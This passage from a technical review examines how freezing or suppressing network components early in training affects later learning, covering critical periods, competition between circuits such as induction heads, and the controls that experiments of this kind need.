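Retrieval improved at every size. Common-sense reasoning improved at four of the six sizes and fell slightly at the other two. The method also raised recall in two 400-million-weight models with other kinds of recurrent layer, from 17.3% to 32.1% in one and from 24.6% to 30.1% in the other.

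The early freeze seems to have changed which layers do retrieval. In the 510-million-weight models, the researchers restricted attention heads one by one to the start of the text and the most recent tokens, beginning with the heads that relied least on distant text. With the new method, retrieval accuracy fell sharply only when the last three heads were restricted, whereas in the ordinary model it fell sharply only with the very last one. This difference remained after training on ten times as many tokens as the freeze had covered.

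When the first stage ended, both versions also discarded their optimiser state, restarted the learning-rate schedule and switched from AdamW to Muon, keeping AdamW for some of the weights. Since both versions did this, the reset alone can't explain the gap between them, and the fresh state rules out stale moments in the released blocks. But the effect of the freeze could still depend on the restart. A high new learning rate might be expected to disrupt an early division of labour, which would make its survival more impressive, but testing this would require a version without the restart.

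Each result comes from a single seed. Recall and RULER improved in all eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, this would happen only once in 256 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The evidence from the loss is weaker. The gap shrinks from 0.020 in the smallest model to 0.006 in the largest. Shen and colleagues fitted curves suggesting that the advantage continues well beyond a billion weights, but the typical error of those fits is 0.013 to 0.014, about twice the gap in the largest model.

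The comparison also can't show whether the benefit comes from favouring attention or just from limiting early learning, which Liu and Gurevych's results suggested can help by itself. Freezing a similar number of weights in other parts of the network would test this.

### Suppressing a structure and then allowing it

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) held back a function rather than a set of weights. They trained BERT, a model that learns to predict hidden words. Around step 20,000, some of its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

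To suppress this syntactic attention, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

For each pair of related words, the penalty used the largest attention weight between them. They set λ to 0.001 at the start of training and changed it to zero at various steps. They also trained models in which the penalty stayed on, and others in which a negative λ rewarded syntactic attention. The table gives averages over three seeds:

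| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar test at step 100,000 | Grammar test at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Brief suppression made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly, and at step 100,000 the loss was significantly lower than with no intervention. By step 300,000 that advantage had disappeared. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the sudden rise in syntactic attention, and long enough suppression prevented it. The worst time to remove the suppression penalty was around step 6,000, while the model was learning an alternative strategy that relied more on distant context.

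Models released later had less time to recover by step 100,000, so Chen and colleagues also compared the models 50,000 steps after release and found the same pattern. Learning rate decay can't explain the failed recoveries either, because the rate was set to fall linearly over a million steps and was still about 91% of its peak at step 100,000. This makes it more likely that the alternative strategy interfered with recovery.

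The explanation for the worst release time is less certain. The learning rate was warming up until step 10,000, so it was about twice as high at step 6,000 as at step 3,000. Adam's moments also contained gradients from the penalty, which was removed at release. Chen and colleagues suspect that a poor optimiser step during a rapid transition can do lasting damage. Repeating the releases with reset moments and a constant learning rate would test this.

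Unlike frozen weights, the attention weights in this intervention kept training throughout, so they could learn to serve the alternative strategy. Once the penalty is removed, an attention head may therefore have to unlearn what it learned under the penalty.

After the advantage in loss had vanished, the predictions of the briefly suppressed and ordinary models still differed more than those of two ordinary models with different seeds. Comparing only the losses at step 300,000 would have missed this lasting effect.

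### Critical periods

Experiments on critical periods test whether a temporary problem early in training does permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took the idea from animals, in which covering one eye early in life can permanently impair that eye's sight. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then on clear ones for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times as high as without blur.

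They then fixed the length of the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of fast learning, and little or none when it began much later. Since the blur always lasted equally long, duration alone can't explain the difference.

Networks recovered from early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that fine detail doesn't exist, and then has to overcome what it has learned. By this reasoning, the greater risk in a freezing experiment may come from what the trainable parts learn during the freeze, since the frozen part learns nothing.

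Measurements of each layer's Fisher information support this. After training on blurred pictures, the network depended mostly on its top layer. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the distribution of Fisher information across layers hardly changed if it ended late.

The learning rate also affects how much a network recovers. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. When clear pictures replaced the blurred ones after 140 epochs, the rate was only 0.0014. Resetting it to 0.1 at that point almost closed the accuracy gap. When early training was limited to 1,000 pictures instead of blurred, the reset closed the gap completely.

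Achille and colleagues found critical periods even with a constant learning rate, so learning rate decay isn't necessary for them. The two results are compatible because early training can lead the network to a solution that interferes with later learning, and a high enough learning rate can move the network away from that solution. Harm that seems permanent may therefore be permanent only under the learning rate schedule the researchers used. If a component fails to recover, researchers should try a higher learning rate and give a baseline run the same increase.

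The designs in these studies separate different things:

| Experiment | Held constant | Changed together |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, recurrent blocks | Release at update 501 | Start and duration |
| Chen and colleagues, syntactic attention | Start at step 0 | Duration and release |
| Achille and colleagues, 40-epoch blur | Duration | Start and release |

The start and duration of a freeze determine when the release happens, so no experiment can vary one of the three while keeping the other two fixed. Researchers need to combine experiments that each hold a different one fixed, or use a constant learning rate so that the release step matters less.

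### How a small lead becomes permanent

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, came closest to isolating competition. Their network summed the outputs of two parallel pathways, each four layers deep. They froze one pathway for 150 epochs and then released it. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, so neither stale moments nor a decaying schedule could affect the result.

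When one pathway was frozen for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature, and the frozen one learned none after its release. A freeze in the middle of training affected only features that the network had not yet learned. A freeze from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference, and both pathways ended with equal shares.

In another run, the researchers froze one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently prevented the other from learning one feature. After release, the frozen pathway learned only that feature, so it was clearly still able to learn. In the earlier run, the other pathway had left it no error to correct.

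The advantage grows with depth. Suppose each pathway has D weights in sequence, all equal to w. With a target of 1, each weight in pathway A changes by

Δw_A = η · w_A^(D−1) · (1 − w_A^D − w_B^D)

and B follows the same rule with the letters exchanged. Let all weights start at 0.1, and freeze B until the weights in A have reached 0.111. For small steps, the final shares are:

| Layers in each pathway | A's share of the final output | B's share |
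|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | More than 99% | Less than 1% |

With one layer, both pathways learn at the same speed after release, so a small lead stays small. With more layers, the pathway that is ahead grows faster, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weights in its pathway, as in the three-vector model.

Real circuits seldom compete for exactly the same data. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed a small transformer that can predict the next token either from a memorised pair or with an induction head. The memorised pairs come first because they are easier to learn. The researchers prove that, once these are firmly in place and the vocabulary is large, the induction circuit's gradient shrinks to a fraction

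f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

of its former size. Here f_r is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.05, the induction circuit keeps 14.5% of its gradient. It will form later, but the memorised pairs can't block it completely because they fail on part of the data. If both numbers were zero, it would have almost nothing to learn from.

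If a released component seems to have lost its role, researchers can test whether it can still learn by adding examples that it could handle and its competitor could not. If it starts learning, its problem was too little error signal, not an inability to learn. Kleinman's experiment with the blocked feature was a version of this test.

Musat and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers that could form an induction circuit from any two of their layers. The initial weights determined which circuit won, but the winner was not always the one with the largest initial weights. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to start out strong, perhaps because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppressed the one in layers 1 and 3. Freezing one component can therefore help another indirectly, by weakening whatever was suppressing it.

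In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) measured how easily the mechanism a network learns can change. They trained transformers on sequences produced by a set of random processes, each with its own rules for which symbol follows which. The network memorised the processes when there were few of them, but with more than about 94, it built an induction head that also worked on new processes.

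Their explanation treats the prediction as a weighted mixture of two circuits:

prediction = ϑ·(circuit A) + (1 − ϑ)·(circuit B)

Training raises ϑ if A predicts better than B, but ϑ also multiplies A's gradient, while 1 − ϑ multiplies B's. If ϑ reaches 0.9, B's gradient is a ninth as strong as A's, other things being equal. One circuit can therefore end up with the larger weight because it was better early on, even if the other would eventually have been better.

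To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in only the induction circuit by reducing the gradient for its previous-token attention, without changing the forward pass. The network then needed about twice as many processes before it used induction. Reducing the gradient works like a partial freeze but avoids a sudden release.

At K = 94, some of the 64 seeds trained on the same processes formed an induction head quickly, while the others had not formed one after 50,000 iterations. An average over these seeds would describe a network that hardly ever occurred. The same could be true near update 125 in the experiment with recurrent blocks, so plotting those seeds separately would be useful.

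Some early leads fade. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares a baseline with language models that started with weights from networks already trained on other data. A model that started from a network trained on English formed induction heads first, and its perplexity advantage peaked at about 30%. The gap mostly closed once the baseline formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training, and later shrank to about 4%. The two models were separate, so the one ahead couldn't reduce the other's learning signal.

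Individual heads can also lose their roles without any intervention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the two most selective induction heads in OLMoE, an open language model, had scores of 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, but 3 and 1 by the end of training. If a released head declines, researchers should check whether the same head declines in the baseline run.

### Controls

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
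|---|---|
| Baseline run | The component, or the network as a whole, would have changed this much anyway |
| Continued-freeze run | The improvement came from other parts of the network, not from the released component |
| Optimiser reset without freezing | The reset itself caused the fast learning or the disruption |
| Start and duration varied separately | An apparent effect of freezing early is really an effect of freezing for longer |
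| Several frozen values | The result depends on the particular weights at which the component stopped |
| Matched learning-rate schedule and data order | A higher learning rate or easier batches caused the difference |
| Several seeds | The result comes from one unusual set of initial weights |

By the time a component is released, the same component in the baseline run has usually finished most of its learning, so almost any released component will seem to learn quickly next to it. A fairer comparison of learning speed starts from the same component weights and changes only the rest of the network.

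Consider a hypothetical attention head that researchers freeze after step 500 and release after step 2,500. They measure how much its induction score rises in the next 100 updates. Every run in the table uses the same batches and learning rates for those updates, and the numbers are invented:

| Run | Head's weights | Rest of the network | Head's optimiser state | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
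| Baseline | Step 2,500 | Step 2,500, nothing frozen | Kept | 0.01 |
| Baseline with reset | Step 2,500 | Step 2,500, nothing frozen | Reset | 0.02 |
| Continued freeze | Step 500 | Step 2,500, head frozen | Not used | 0.01 |
| Release | Step 500 | Step 2,500, head frozen until now | Kept | 0.40 |
| Release with reset | Step 500 | Step 2,500, head frozen until now | Reset | 0.24 |
| Release into the earlier network | Step 500 | Step 500 | Reset | 0.06 |

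The apparent catch-up effect, relative to the baseline, is 0.39, but 0.16 of this came from the head's old optimiser state, since resetting that state lowers the head's rise from 0.40 to 0.24. In the last two rows, the head has the same weights, fresh optimiser state, learning rate and data, but in one of them the rest of the network has trained for another 2,000 steps. We can attribute the difference between these rows, 0.18 of the fast learning, to that extra training.

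If this difference averaged 0.18 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a single seed could plausibly give anything from about zero to almost 0.4. Averaging ten seeds would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. The researchers should still report each seed's result, because the same average could come from eight heads that gained about 0.22 and two that gained almost nothing because another head had already taken over their role.
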